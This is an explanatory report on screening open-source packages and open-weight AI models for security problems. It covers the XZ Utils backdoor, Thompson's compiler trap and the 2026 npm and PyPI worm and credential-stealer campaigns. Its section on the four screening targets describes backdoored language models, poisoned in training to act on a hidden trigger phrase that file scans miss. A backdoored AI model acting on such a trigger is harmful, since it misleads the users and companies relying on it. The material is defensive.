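# Security screening of open-source code and AI models used in commercial products

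## How open-source code and models enter products, and what screening looks for

Open-source software is code that its authors publish for anyone to read, copy and reuse, usually free of charge. Most commercial software consists largely of it. Companies also increasingly use open-weight AI models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) anyone can download. Most of this code and most of these models come from people the companies don't know. Security screening means checking them, before and after they go into a product, for flaws an attacker could exploit and for anything harmful that someone inserted on purpose.

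Developers get the code in units called packages from public stores called registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. They get models from model hubs, the best known being Hugging Face. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026.

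### One app, from the first command to release

A hypothetical company sells a customer-service app. Customers type complaints into a web page, one model sorts the complaints by tone, and a second model drafts replies. The developer starts with the web server and runs `npm install axios`. This installs Axios, a real package that lets programs send web requests and that npm serves more than 100 million times a week.

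The command downloads axios and adds it to the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages the developer requested by name, called direct dependencies. npm also downloads the packages axios depends on, and the packages those depend on in turn. These are transitive dependencies, which the developer didn't choose and usually never sees.

Until July 2026, npm also ran any install scripts in the packages by default. These scripts execute during installation on the developer's machine, with the developer's access. Version 12 ended that default, so scripts from dependencies now run only if the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Under the procedure in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the developer lists the packages that have scripts to run, approves the trusted ones, and saves the approvals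 in the manifest.

The number of dependencies a project brings in varies by registry. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted dependencies for 50 popular projects in each of ten registries. The npm projects averaged 30.9 direct dependencies, including tools needed only during development, and 52.8 transitive ones. Python projects averaged 4.2 direct and 6.1 transitive dependencies, while Java projects averaged 5.4 and 74.9. Many of the sampled projects are used to build other software, so an app that combines several of them may well have more dependencies. Some unusual packages also far exceed the average. *PyPitfall* (2025) describes a Python package with 117 dependencies across 23 levels.

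Axios's maintainers could have changed it before it reached the developer, and so could anyone who got hold of a maintainer's account. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that in March 2026 North Korean attackers tricked the maintainer, took over the account and published versions of axios with one extra dependency, which installed a backdoor. The bad versions were removed from the registry within three hours. A developer who ran the same command during those hours could have received them if nothing held the project to an older version.

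The maintainers of every transitive package have the same power over the part they supply. Attackers can also target the automated build systems that many projects use to turn source code into packages and publish them. GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* describes how attackers usually get their code to run in one project's build workflow, collect the credentials they find there, and use them to publish infected versions of other packages. In November 2026, attackers abused the Ethersphere project's release workflows to publish malicious versions of its own software, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026).

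The part of the app that calls the models is written in Python and uses agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for AI agents, which the developer installs. The date matters here too, because on 17 November 2026 an attacker published two releases of the genuine package that stole cloud credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). The second release went up after PyPI had quarantined the first. The stealer was in a file that Python processes every time it starts, so it ran whether or not any program used the framework, which continued to work normally. Blocking install scripts would not have been enough, because a start-up file runs without one.

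Some of what the developer installs never reaches a customer but still needs screening. The code style checker, the test runner and the bundler, which packs the web page into a few files, all come from registries and bring their own dependencies. They run on developers' machines and on the build server, where they can often reach the keys to the company's cloud accounts, and a compromised bundler could alter the app while packing it. The agent-framework stealer was made for such machines. It copied stored credentials and also tried to request new ones from cloud services, so changing the old passwords afterwards would not have been a complete remedy.

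Then come the two models. For sorting complaints by tone, the developer might pick a popular sentiment classifier from Hugging Face. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed one with over 655,000 downloads. Scanners had publicly flagged it because loading its file can run code, yet it turned up in 449 code repositories, and other people had trained 24 further models from it. (A flag of this kind warns of what could happen on loading, which is a weaker finding than planted malware.)

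Many people could have shaped the model that drafts replies, and some of them are unknown. They include the laboratory that trained it and anyone who later trained it further, shrank it to run on cheaper hardware, or uploaded it again under another name. Hugging Face (2026), in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

A model can depend on other models as well as on the laboratory that released it, because developers now use models to write, filter and grade training data. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built a tool that traces these links through public documents. For four model releases, it found 1,060 links, in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the models' own developers had not known about. The tool can find only documented links, so the true number is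 probably higher.

On release day, the company's build server downloads the packages again, combines them with the developer's code and the models, and puts the result on the company's servers. Anyone who controls the build server could make a last change at this point. The company's staff may have written only a small part of the software that now runs.

### Why one bad component reaches so many products

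Reuse is reasonable, since writing a replacement for axios would take a long time and would probably produce something worse. But it also makes a single break-in more valuable to an attacker. Tens of thousands of other packages depend on axios, and after three hours of exposure Google's threat analysts were helping affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries, as Vanderlee and Carrera report. Model use is at least as concentrated. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads. A bad change to one of those 200 could reach a great many products, whereas a bad upload of a rarely downloaded model would harm hardly anyone.

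Updates can also change a product's code without anyone deciding to change it, because a manifest often lists a range of acceptable versions instead of one. For example, according to the programming tutorial site Baeldung, a caret before the version number, as in ^4.17.21, lets npm accept newer minor versions automatically. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact versions from one installation and holding the project to them until somebody updates them. npm writes a lock file by default, but in Arafat's comparison, PyPI and Maven, the Java registry, do not.

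Bots often handle updates. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, checks for new versions and proposes them to the developer. Since July 2026 it has waited three days before proposing an ordinary update, which would have been more than enough time in the axios case. The delay helps only if someone else finds the malicious code in the meantime. Delaying every update would also leave existing vulnerabilities open for longer, so Dependabot proposes security fixes immediately.

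Few people read the open-source code that enters a product. In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 285 Rust developers, and only 24% said they often review a dependency before adding or updating it. More of them, 51%, said they often rely on the contributors' reputation, but an attacker who steals a contributor's account also gains that contributor's reputation. A business that buys the finished app usually receives no source code to read.

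Developers seem even less likely to check models than code. Nguyen and colleagues mined Python code from 817 repositories for recurring patterns in how developers load flagged models. None of the patterns they found included a check of where the model came from.

### Four things to look for

A known vulnerability is a flaw, usually unintentional, that somebody has found and entered in a public database along with the affected versions. An unknown vulnerability is the same kind of flaw before anyone has reported it. Malicious code is code that somebody wrote to harm whoever installs or runs it. The fourth target of screening, harmful learned behaviour, exists only in models. A model can learn such behaviour, for instance from training data that an attacker tampered with, even if its files contain no harmful code.

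Companies tend to use "scanning" for all of these, but one scan doesn't cover them all. Suppose the invented company installs the malicious agent-framework release and checks it against a vulnerability database before anyone has reported it. The check finds nothing because the database has no entry yet. A tool that looks for unknown flaws would probably miss it too, because the stealer read stored settings and sent a web request, which legitimate programs also do routinely. A malware detector, meanwhile, can correctly pass a package that is vulnerable because its author forgot to check a password.

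The gap is widest for models. Microsoft's February 2026 research on backdoors in language models describes a model as a set of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malware scanning is a sensible first defence for the code. The weights, however, are large tables of numbers, and a poisoned model has learned to do what the attacker chose when it sees a certain phrase. If the app's reply-drafting model had learned to promise a full refund to anyone who used an unusual phrase, a malware scan could still pass every file.

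### The families of checks

Composition analysis starts from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners recommend listing every component, including transitive dependencies, with its version and a hash (a fingerprint of the file). A tool such as Google's OSV-Scanner then compares a project's dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities. The guidance also applies to AI software, but a model's name, version and hash do not describe what the model learned.

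Static analysis uses fixed rules or an AI model to check code, without running it, for dangerous mistakes or suspicious combinations of actions, such as collecting passwords and then opening a network connection. It can cover parts of a program that rarely run, but it can miss problems in code that is disguised or that a package downloads only later.

In dynamic analysis, the tester runs the package on an isolated machine and records which files it touches and which network addresses it contacts. Disguising the code helps an attacker less here, because the code has to act to do harm. However, the tester sees only one run, and code that waits for a certain date or a certain kind of computer may do nothing during that run.

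Signing and provenance concern a package's origin. A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. A provenance attestation adds a signed link to the source code and build instructions. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, this lets developers verify where and how a package was built before they download it.

Neither assesses the contents, and an attacker inside the genuine build system can get round both. This happened in the TanStack attack, which SLSA (2026), a project that grades the security of build systems, analysed in May 2026. An earlier workflow run had planted harmful material in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse, and the build then exposed its own signing identity. npm's built-in provenance meets SLSA's second level. According to SLSA, a build system that met the third level would have blocked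 the poisoned cache.

In behavioural tests, testers give a model inputs and judge its outputs. This works fairly well for behaviour the testers have thought of, such as rude replies or invented refund policies. A hidden trigger is much harder to find because a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, so backdoor scanners also look for traces of the backdoor inside the model.

### Counting what a tool catches

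A tool can fail by missing a bad item or by flagging a good one, and a single accuracy figure can hide both kinds of failure. As a made-up example, suppose the company screens 10,000 packages, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the tool catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the alarms are therefore false, despite the high recall and low false positive rate.

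Precision also depends on how common malware is in the pile. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the malicious share of all items:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

If only 10 of the 10,000 packages are malicious, the same tool catches 9 of them and raises about 200 false alarms, each of which someone has to review. Precision drops to roughly 4%. Precision measured on a test set that is half malware is therefore a poor guide to precision in everyday use, when nearly everything a developer installs is harmless.

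Recall is hard to measure in daily use. A company can count its alarms and, with some work, sort the true from the false, but it cannot count the malicious packages it missed until somebody discovers them. Recall figures therefore come from tests on items that researchers labelled beforehand, and they hold for malware that resembles the test malware.

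## The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024

XZ Utils is a free package for compressing data, and nearly every Linux distribution includes it. (A distribution is a complete operating system assembled from thousands of open-source packages.) In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in the two newest releases of XZ. It would have let its owner run commands on an affected server without logging in. Both were official releases, published by one of the project's two maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan and had contributed useful work for more than two years.

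### Two years of patches

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format in the 2000s, with some help, and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan sent a first patch, a settings file for text editors, to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. Russ Cox, who reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), found nothing wrong with the small fixes that followed, even in retrospect.

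In April 2022, strangers began to complain about how XZ was maintained. Someone using the name Jigar Kumar wrote that patches sat on the mailing list for years, and added in June that nothing would progress until XZ had a new maintainer. Another, using the name Dennis Ens, suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Collin answered that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. Many of the complainers' email addresses never appeared anywhere else on the internet, so Cox thinks somebody probably invented them to push Collin into sharing control.

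Jia Tan could merge changes directly by 30 December 2022 and built a release for the first time, version 5.4.2, on 18 March 2023. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) counted 24 proposed changes to XZ that Jia Tan merged without anyone else reviewing them.

The new position also gave Jia Tan some control over how bugs in XZ were detected and reported. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to find bugs. In March 2023, Jia Tan changed its settings to receive the bug reports about XZ. In July, Jia Tan disabled a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts, but only in OSS-Fuzz's builds. A few weeks earlier, another stranger, "Hans Jansen", had contributed the code that used this feature. The backdoor later relied on the same feature.

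### How the backdoor got into the packages

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added some files to the repository's test folder. Developers need odd and damaged compressed files to test a compression library, and nobody can read such files as source code. Two of the added files contained the backdoor's machine code in disguised form, but they did nothing by themselves.

The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the compressed bundle of source code from which distributions have traditionally built their packages. The archive included a build script that was missing from the public repository. When a distribution built XZ, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into XZ's library, liblzma. According to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), the script did this only on 64-bit Linux for PC-type processors,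 and only when building a Debian or RPM package (Fedora and openSUSE use RPM).

The target was sshd, the server program through which administrators log in to Linux machines remotely. The original version doesn't use the compression library liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. This made liblzma a transitive dependency of sshd, so code inside liblzma could replace a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key.

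Jia Tan then ran into two problems. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma, which would apparently have defeated the attack, and systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had also started to report errors in liblzma on Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan published a sham fix on 8 March, replaced the two test files on 9 March, and released 5.6.1 the same day.

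Most distributions that picked up these versions put them only into pre-release or fast-moving editions. Debian added 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. Its stable releases never received it, according to Debian's *CVE-2024-3094*. openSUSE's Tumbleweed and MicroOS carried the bad versions from 7 to 28 March (Meissner, 2024, *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*), but openSUSE Leap and the commercial SUSE Linux Enterprise did not. Red Hat (2024) found them in Fedora's development edition, Rawhide, and in the Fedora 40 beta, where it believed the injection had not taken effect. No version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux had them.

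Arch Linux and NixOS had distributed 5.6.1 too, but their sshd doesn't load liblzma. The maintainers of Mint, Gentoo, Amazon Linux and Alpine reported that their systems were unaffected, according to Indiana University (2024). On 28 March, Jia Tan filed a request for Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 from Debian.

### Why the usual checks were silent

A company that ran composition analysis in early March would have found XZ 5.6.0 among its components, with no known vulnerability listed for it. CVE-2024-3094 did not exist until Freund reported the backdoor privately on 28 March, 33 days after the release, so waiting a few days to update would have made no difference.

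Checking the signatures would have falsely reassured users, because the signatures were valid and came from someone authorized to make them. Collin, writing as Larhzu, states in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed both archives.

Reviewing the repository or running static analysis on it could not have revealed the script that activated the backdoor, because Jia Tan never put it there. Running the software in a test environment had a better chance of exposing the backdoor, but it stayed inactive unless several conditions held. For instance, the program had to be sshd in its usual location, and certain debugging settings had to be absent. When Freund first started sshd by hand instead of through systemd, the symptoms disappeared.

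### A slow login

Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, was not looking for malware. Over several weeks, logins to machines running Debian's unstable branch had used a surprising amount of processor time, and Valgrind had shown errors. In the comparison Freund later published, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it.

Freund recorded which instructions the processor executed and traced the extra work to liblzma. The delay came from the backdoor searching the tables of function names in memory for the function it was designed to replace. Freund first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then traced the problem to the project's own archives and published the findings on 29 March.

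The discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor is poor evidence that openness protects users. The backdoor was found because its inefficient code caused a half-second delay and an engineer was curious enough to investigate. A faster backdoor might well have reached stable Linux releases.

Collin reviewed the project's history and released version 5.6.2, without the backdoor, on 29 May 2024. Larabel (2024) reported in *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* that Sam James had joined as a supporting maintainer.

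The backdoor was still present in some files on Docker Hub in August 2025. Docker Hub is a public store from which many companies download container images, ready-made bundles of an operating system and programs, to start their own systems. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) listed more than 35 images there that contained the backdoor, including 12 Debian images and others built on top of them. Binarly sells scanning software, but it published the fingerprint of each image, so anyone can check. It searched only a small part of Docker Hub and only Debian-based images, so the true number is probably higher.

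Debian's maintainers left the images up after Binarly asked for their removal. The practical danger is limited, since an attacker would need the backdoor's key and a network connection to a container that runs sshd. Composition analysis handles this case well because vulnerability databases now list the version numbers, so a company that scans its images should find the affected versions.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

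The altered build script was in the archive but not in the repository, so a file-by-file comparison would have listed it, along with many harmless files. Maintainers usually add generated files, such as manual pages and configuration scripts, to an archive so that others can build the program with fewer tools. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) discusses a proposal to run such a comparison in NixOS and concludes that it doesn't really work in practice because innocent differences are too common.

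That may be too pessimistic for XZ. The script was a doctored copy of a standard file that many projects use, so comparing it with the published original would have isolated the added lines. But somebody would still have had to understand those lines, and Jia Tan had written them to look like ordinary, well-commented build code.

Projects can make their release archives reproducible, as PostgreSQL's developers have, so that anyone can regenerate an archive from the repository and treat any difference as a warning. Distributions can also build from GitHub's snapshot of the repository instead of the maintainer's archive. Arch Linux began building XZ from the repository on 28 March 2024. The source for a 5.6.1 package built this way would have contained the two test files but nothing to activate them.

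Both remedies depend on a clean repository, and Jia Tan had permission to change it. Jia Tan could technically have put the build script there as well, where more people might have read it.

### Rebuilding the package

Anyone who downloads a finished package has to trust that it was built from its stated source code. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. Independent parties can then rebuild a package and compare it with the distributed one. A mismatch may mean that somebody tampered with the build server, but differences in timestamps and folder names are much more common causes.

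An ordinary reproducible-build check would not have detected the XZ backdoor. Debian built its package from Jia Tan's archive, so independent parties who repeated the build from the same archive would have obtained an identical backdoored library. Reproducible builds would have been more useful in the clean-up. On 30 March Debian halted its builds and reinstalled its build machines, apparently in case the bad library had affected them. Rebuilding other packages on clean machines and comparing the results is a direct way to find out whether it had.

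Malka proposed a variation that does address the XZ case. The program is built once from the maintainer's archive and once from GitHub's snapshot, and the two resulting libraries are compared. If the extras in the archive are harmless, the libraries should be identical. They were identical when Malka tried this on the backdoored 5.6.1 in NixOS, because the malicious script runs only when it detects a Debian or RPM package build. Once Malka set a variable that made the build look like an RPM build, the libraries differed, and the one from Jia Tan's archive was 48 kilobytes larger. The method would therefore have detected the backdoor at Debian or Fedora, where it was active, but not in NixOS's own unmodified builds.

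The comparison also requires software that builds identically each time. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from 2017 to 2023 snapshots of the Nix collection, on which NixOS is built. Between 69% and 91% were bit-identical, and the share rose over time.

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports that in November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in Debian's stable release for ordinary PCs were reproducible, against 75.8% of Arch's. On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported 97.2% for the same type of machine in forky, the next Debian release, with 512 source packages still failing. The two Debian figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 figure comes from a newer service that tries to recreate the packages Debian ships, while the 2023 figure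 comes from one that deliberately varies the build conditions as a stress test.

In the same week, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian now requires packages to be reproducible. Debian's software keeps a new package out of the testing branch if nobody can reproduce it, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Packages that already couldn't be reproduced may stay for now. In *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) invites maintainers who can't fix a package to apply for an exception.

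A company that runs Debian can install a small program, debian-repro-status, that lists which of its packages others have reproduced. On the system in Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages had failed to reproduce. Levsen also asks for more people to run rebuilding services, of which Debian has five or six. A company that relies on only one is trusting that service's operator instead of Debian.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

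Rebuilding a program from source assumes that the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, can be trusted. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why this assumption is a weakness. Thompson first gave a compiler a rule that added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source could have found this rule, so Thompson added a second one that inserted both rules whenever the compiler compiled a compiler. After compiling the altered source once, Thompson could delete the rules from the source and keep the compiled compiler, which would still insert them.

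From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean, but each compiler inserted the trap into the next compiler it built. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, cannot protect anyone who uses untrusted tools. Reproducible builds don't help either if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler, because they all get the same corrupted result.

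David A. Wheeler's 2005 paper *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a method for checking a suspect compiler. It requires a second compiler, T, preferably from people unconnected with the first. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable and s its source code. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling s with A itself.

1. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
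2. Compile s with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B have different machine code because T translates source code in its own way. But if both are faithful to s, they must produce the same output from the same input, so C should be identical to A. If A carries Thompson's trap, C will lack it and the two will not match. This again assumes reproducibility, meaning that compiling the same source twice gives the same result.

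T may contain a trap of its own, as long as that trap doesn't react to s. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to fool the test, and the defender chooses T. Wheeler later gave a formal proof and applied the method to GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, using Intel's compiler as T.

Developers of some distributions reduce the amount of software they have to trust. Guix developers, for example, start from a 357-byte program, small enough to inspect by hand, and use it to build a series of larger tools until they have a modern compiler.

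Distributions use xz to unpack the source code of other programs, so a corrupted copy could in theory alter that code while unpacking it. It could also have interfered with Malka's second build, because the tools for that build depend on xz. Malka considers such an attack extremely complex, and nobody has reported that Jia Tan tried it.

### Harmful code in plain view

A match in Wheeler's test shows that a compiler corresponds to its source. Like the other comparisons, it cannot detect malicious code in the source itself, and XZ's repository contained an example of such code. On 28 February 2024, a change introduced a subtle typo into the build step that checks for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program may access. The typo made the check fail every time, so anyone who built XZ this way got it without Landlock. The repository lists Collin as the change's committer, but Cox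 thinks Collin probably just missed the typo.

Comparing archives, rebuilds and compilers would have shown no discrepancy in this line. A reviewer or an AI tool searching the code might have found it but reported it as a typo. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that industry participants at a September 2025 meeting on supply-chain security agreed that a single change seldom reveals its author's intent, and that detection still relies on human judgment and imperfect rules of thumb. They discussed requiring a second person to review each change. For XZ, that reviewer would have been Collin, whose trust Jia Tan had spent two years gaining.

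Some researchers have therefore tried to identify malicious contributors instead of malicious code. Nealon searched the contribution records of XZ and 19 comparable projects for two patterns. The first was a contributor who had begun merging their own changes without review within two years of joining. The second was a contributor who had written more than 5% of a project's changes while being active for less than 20% of its history. Each search returned Jia Tan and three other people, but those three turned out to be harmless.

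Nealon took the criteria from published accounts of the XZ attack, so it is unsurprising that the searches found Jia Tan. The false alarms are more informative. The search for unreviewed merges wrongly flagged three of 1,996 people, or about 0.15%. At that rate, a search of 100,000 contributors would flag around 150 innocent people, and nobody knows whether the 100,000 would include even one real attacker.

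Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, looked for warning signs in XZ's history. Between January 2022 and June 2024, Jia Tan's commits changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with 47 for Collin's. The final malicious changes came at unusual hours, and an analysis of writing style hinted that two people might have shared the account. But Jia Tan had sometimes submitted harmless code at odd hours too, and all these signs come from one case in which the researchers already knew the culprit. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), another analysis of the attack, acknowledges that such a pattern is still hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic newcomer's.

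Only one of the harmless contributors appeared in both of Nealon's searches. That person had recently taken over as main maintainer of PCRE2, a widely used text-matching library. Nealon discovered only by checking the case manually that the handover had followed an in-person meeting with the previous maintainer.

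## The TeamPCP attacks of 2026 on packages and security tools

Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years earning permission to publish XZ. Most of the large attacks since then have been quicker because the attackers stole publishing access from people who already had it.

In September 2025, a worm (malware that spreads itself) called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for npm tokens, secret codes that let a program publish packages in the developer's name. It then added itself to the developer's other packages and published new versions of them. Anyone who installed one of those versions could then spread the worm in the same way.

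Checking a package's name or publisher didn't help, since both were genuine. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, regards the worm as the end of a period when npm attacks were mostly a nuisance, such as isolated packages whose names were misspellings of popular ones. Vanderlee and Carrera cite an Open Source Security Foundation count in which reports of malicious packages rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025.

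A criminal group that calls itself TeamPCP began using the method in 2026. Google's analysts tracked the group across PyPI, npm and Docker Hub from February to May. The group made money by selling what it stole or by working with gangs that extort companies.

### Trivy and LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it on every build in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated workflows, usually through a ready-made step called trivy-action.

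The attackers first got into Trivy's workflows in late February 2026, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the ones it missed to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

They also tampered with versions that people were already using. A workflow normally refers to trivy-action by a tag, a label such as "0.34.0" that points to one state of the code. Anyone who controls the repository can move a tag to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code and copied the original authors' names, dates and messages so the changes looked years old. Workflows that used those tags loaded the malicious code the next time they ran, even if nobody had edited them.

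The malicious script collected passwords and keys from the build machine, sent them to the attackers, and then ran the real scan. Users got the scan results they expected, so they had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

A scanner is a dependency, though companies rarely think of it as one, and it often runs where valuable secrets are stored. It has to read the code it scans, but it doesn't need the password for publishing that code, which many workflows keep in the same place.

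LiteLLM is a Python library that gives a program one common way to call models from many companies, so the customer-service app from the first section could easily contain it. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), two of LiteLLM's leaders explain that all the steps of their build shared one environment, which held long-lived publishing credentials, and that the build installed Trivy without specifying a version. They believe that a compromised copy of Trivy took the credentials during a security scan.

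On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The first, 1.82.7, had a credential stealer in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway. The second, 1.82.8, added a start-up file like the one attackers later put into Microsoft's agent-framework.

Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks and other AI tools could have installed it as a transitive dependency. Users of the official Docker image were unaffected because that image pins every package it installs to a specific version.

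The malicious code was never in LiteLLM's public repository, so comparing the package with the repository would have exposed it. LiteLLM's team made this comparison after the attack to confirm that 20 earlier releases were clean. The comparison is difficult for projects like XZ because of their many generated files.

### The waves of April and May

The next attacks spread by themselves, as Shai-Hulud had. On 22 April a malicious version of the npm package for the password manager Bitwarden appeared. The same campaign reached the Docker images, workflow steps and editor extensions of Checkmarx, another maker of security scanners. By then TeamPCP had attacked the tools of at least two security companies within about five weeks. Security tools are attractive targets because developers give them wide access.

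On 29 April the worm, now called Mini Shai-Hulud, infected four packages that developers use to build applications on SAP's business software. Unit 42 puts their combined downloads at about 570,000 a week. An install script downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run the stealer. The stealer looked for cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and the settings of AI coding tools. If it found a usable npm token, it added the same install script to the victim's packages, raised their version numbers by one step and published them.

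Composition analysis would have missed these packages at first, as it missed XZ, but static analysis had a better chance of catching them. The stealer was a single 11.7-megabyte file, very large for such a package, and the attackers had scrambled its text to hide suspicious words. A tool that compared the new version with the previous one could have flagged the file for its size alone.

On 12 May somebody published the worm's complete source code on GitHub. GitHub took it down, but copies had already spread, so other attackers could run the same kind of campaign. A week later the worm used one maintainer's npm account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. Most of the packages belonged to AntV, a collection of tools for drawing charts and maps. The attackers set the version numbers slightly above the real ones, so a project that accepted newer minor versions and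 had no lock file would install the malicious version automatically. One package went from 2.2.0 to 2.4.0.

### TanStack and its valid attestations

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. One of them alone has over 12.7 million downloads a week.

Its maintainers had already stopped using long-lived npm tokens. When their release workflow runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived identity token that npm accepts as permission to publish, so there is no stored password to steal.

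The attackers still got in on 11 May 2026. Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), which traeai reposted, gives the maintainers' account. A stranger proposed a change to the code, and a workflow that measures the size of such changes automatically ran the new code, which planted altered tools in a cache that the release workflow also used. The stranger then emptied the proposal and closed it.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered tools from the cache, and they copied the identity token from the build machine's memory. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the tools used this token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The workflow never reached its normal publishing step because its tests had failed.

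All 84 versions had valid provenance attestations. A company that checked them would have correctly concluded that TanStack's release workflow had built the packages from TanStack's repository.

SLSA grades attestations by how hard they are to forge:

- At level 1, a record exists of how someone built the package, but it may be unsigned.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one.
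- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the steps inside a build.

None of the levels covers whether the code is harmless.

Published accounts disagree about which SLSA level TanStack's packages had. Unit 42 and a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News, put them at level 3. SLSA itself puts npm at level 2, which is more convincing because level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache.

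Level 3 would not have prevented the next case, in which the build system worked properly but the code in the repositories was malicious. On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without code review. The normal workflows then built and published at least 32 infected packages, again with valid attestations. The malware, called Miasma, was closely related to Mini Shai-Hulud, but the source code was public by then, so nobody can say with confidence who used it.

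Unit 42 recommends that projects set npm to accept releases only from one named workflow on a protected branch, where changes need approval. This might well have stopped the Red Hat attack, because the malicious code was not on any branch. It apparently would not have stopped the May attack, although Unit 42 blames TanStack's looser setting for that attack too. By Linsley's account, the hijacked run was the real release workflow on the main branch.

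An independent rebuild could have caught the compromised TanStack packages. The main branch was clean, so building from it on a clean machine would have produced packages that differed from those on npm. But npm doesn't require packages to be reproducible, and a rebuild would have had to happen within minutes to protect the first users. In the XZ attack, a rebuild from the same archive would have matched the distributed version.

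Attestations are still useful against simpler attacks. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their files directly to PyPI with stolen credentials. If LiteLLM's releases had normally come with attestations, the missing attestations on these two versions would have been a warning.

### What reached companies

By the end of 11 May the worm had spread from TanStack to 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral and 57 packages from the automation company UiPath. Unit 42 estimates that the affected packages had 520 million downloads in total. This figure measures the packages' popularity, and far fewer people must have installed a malicious version.

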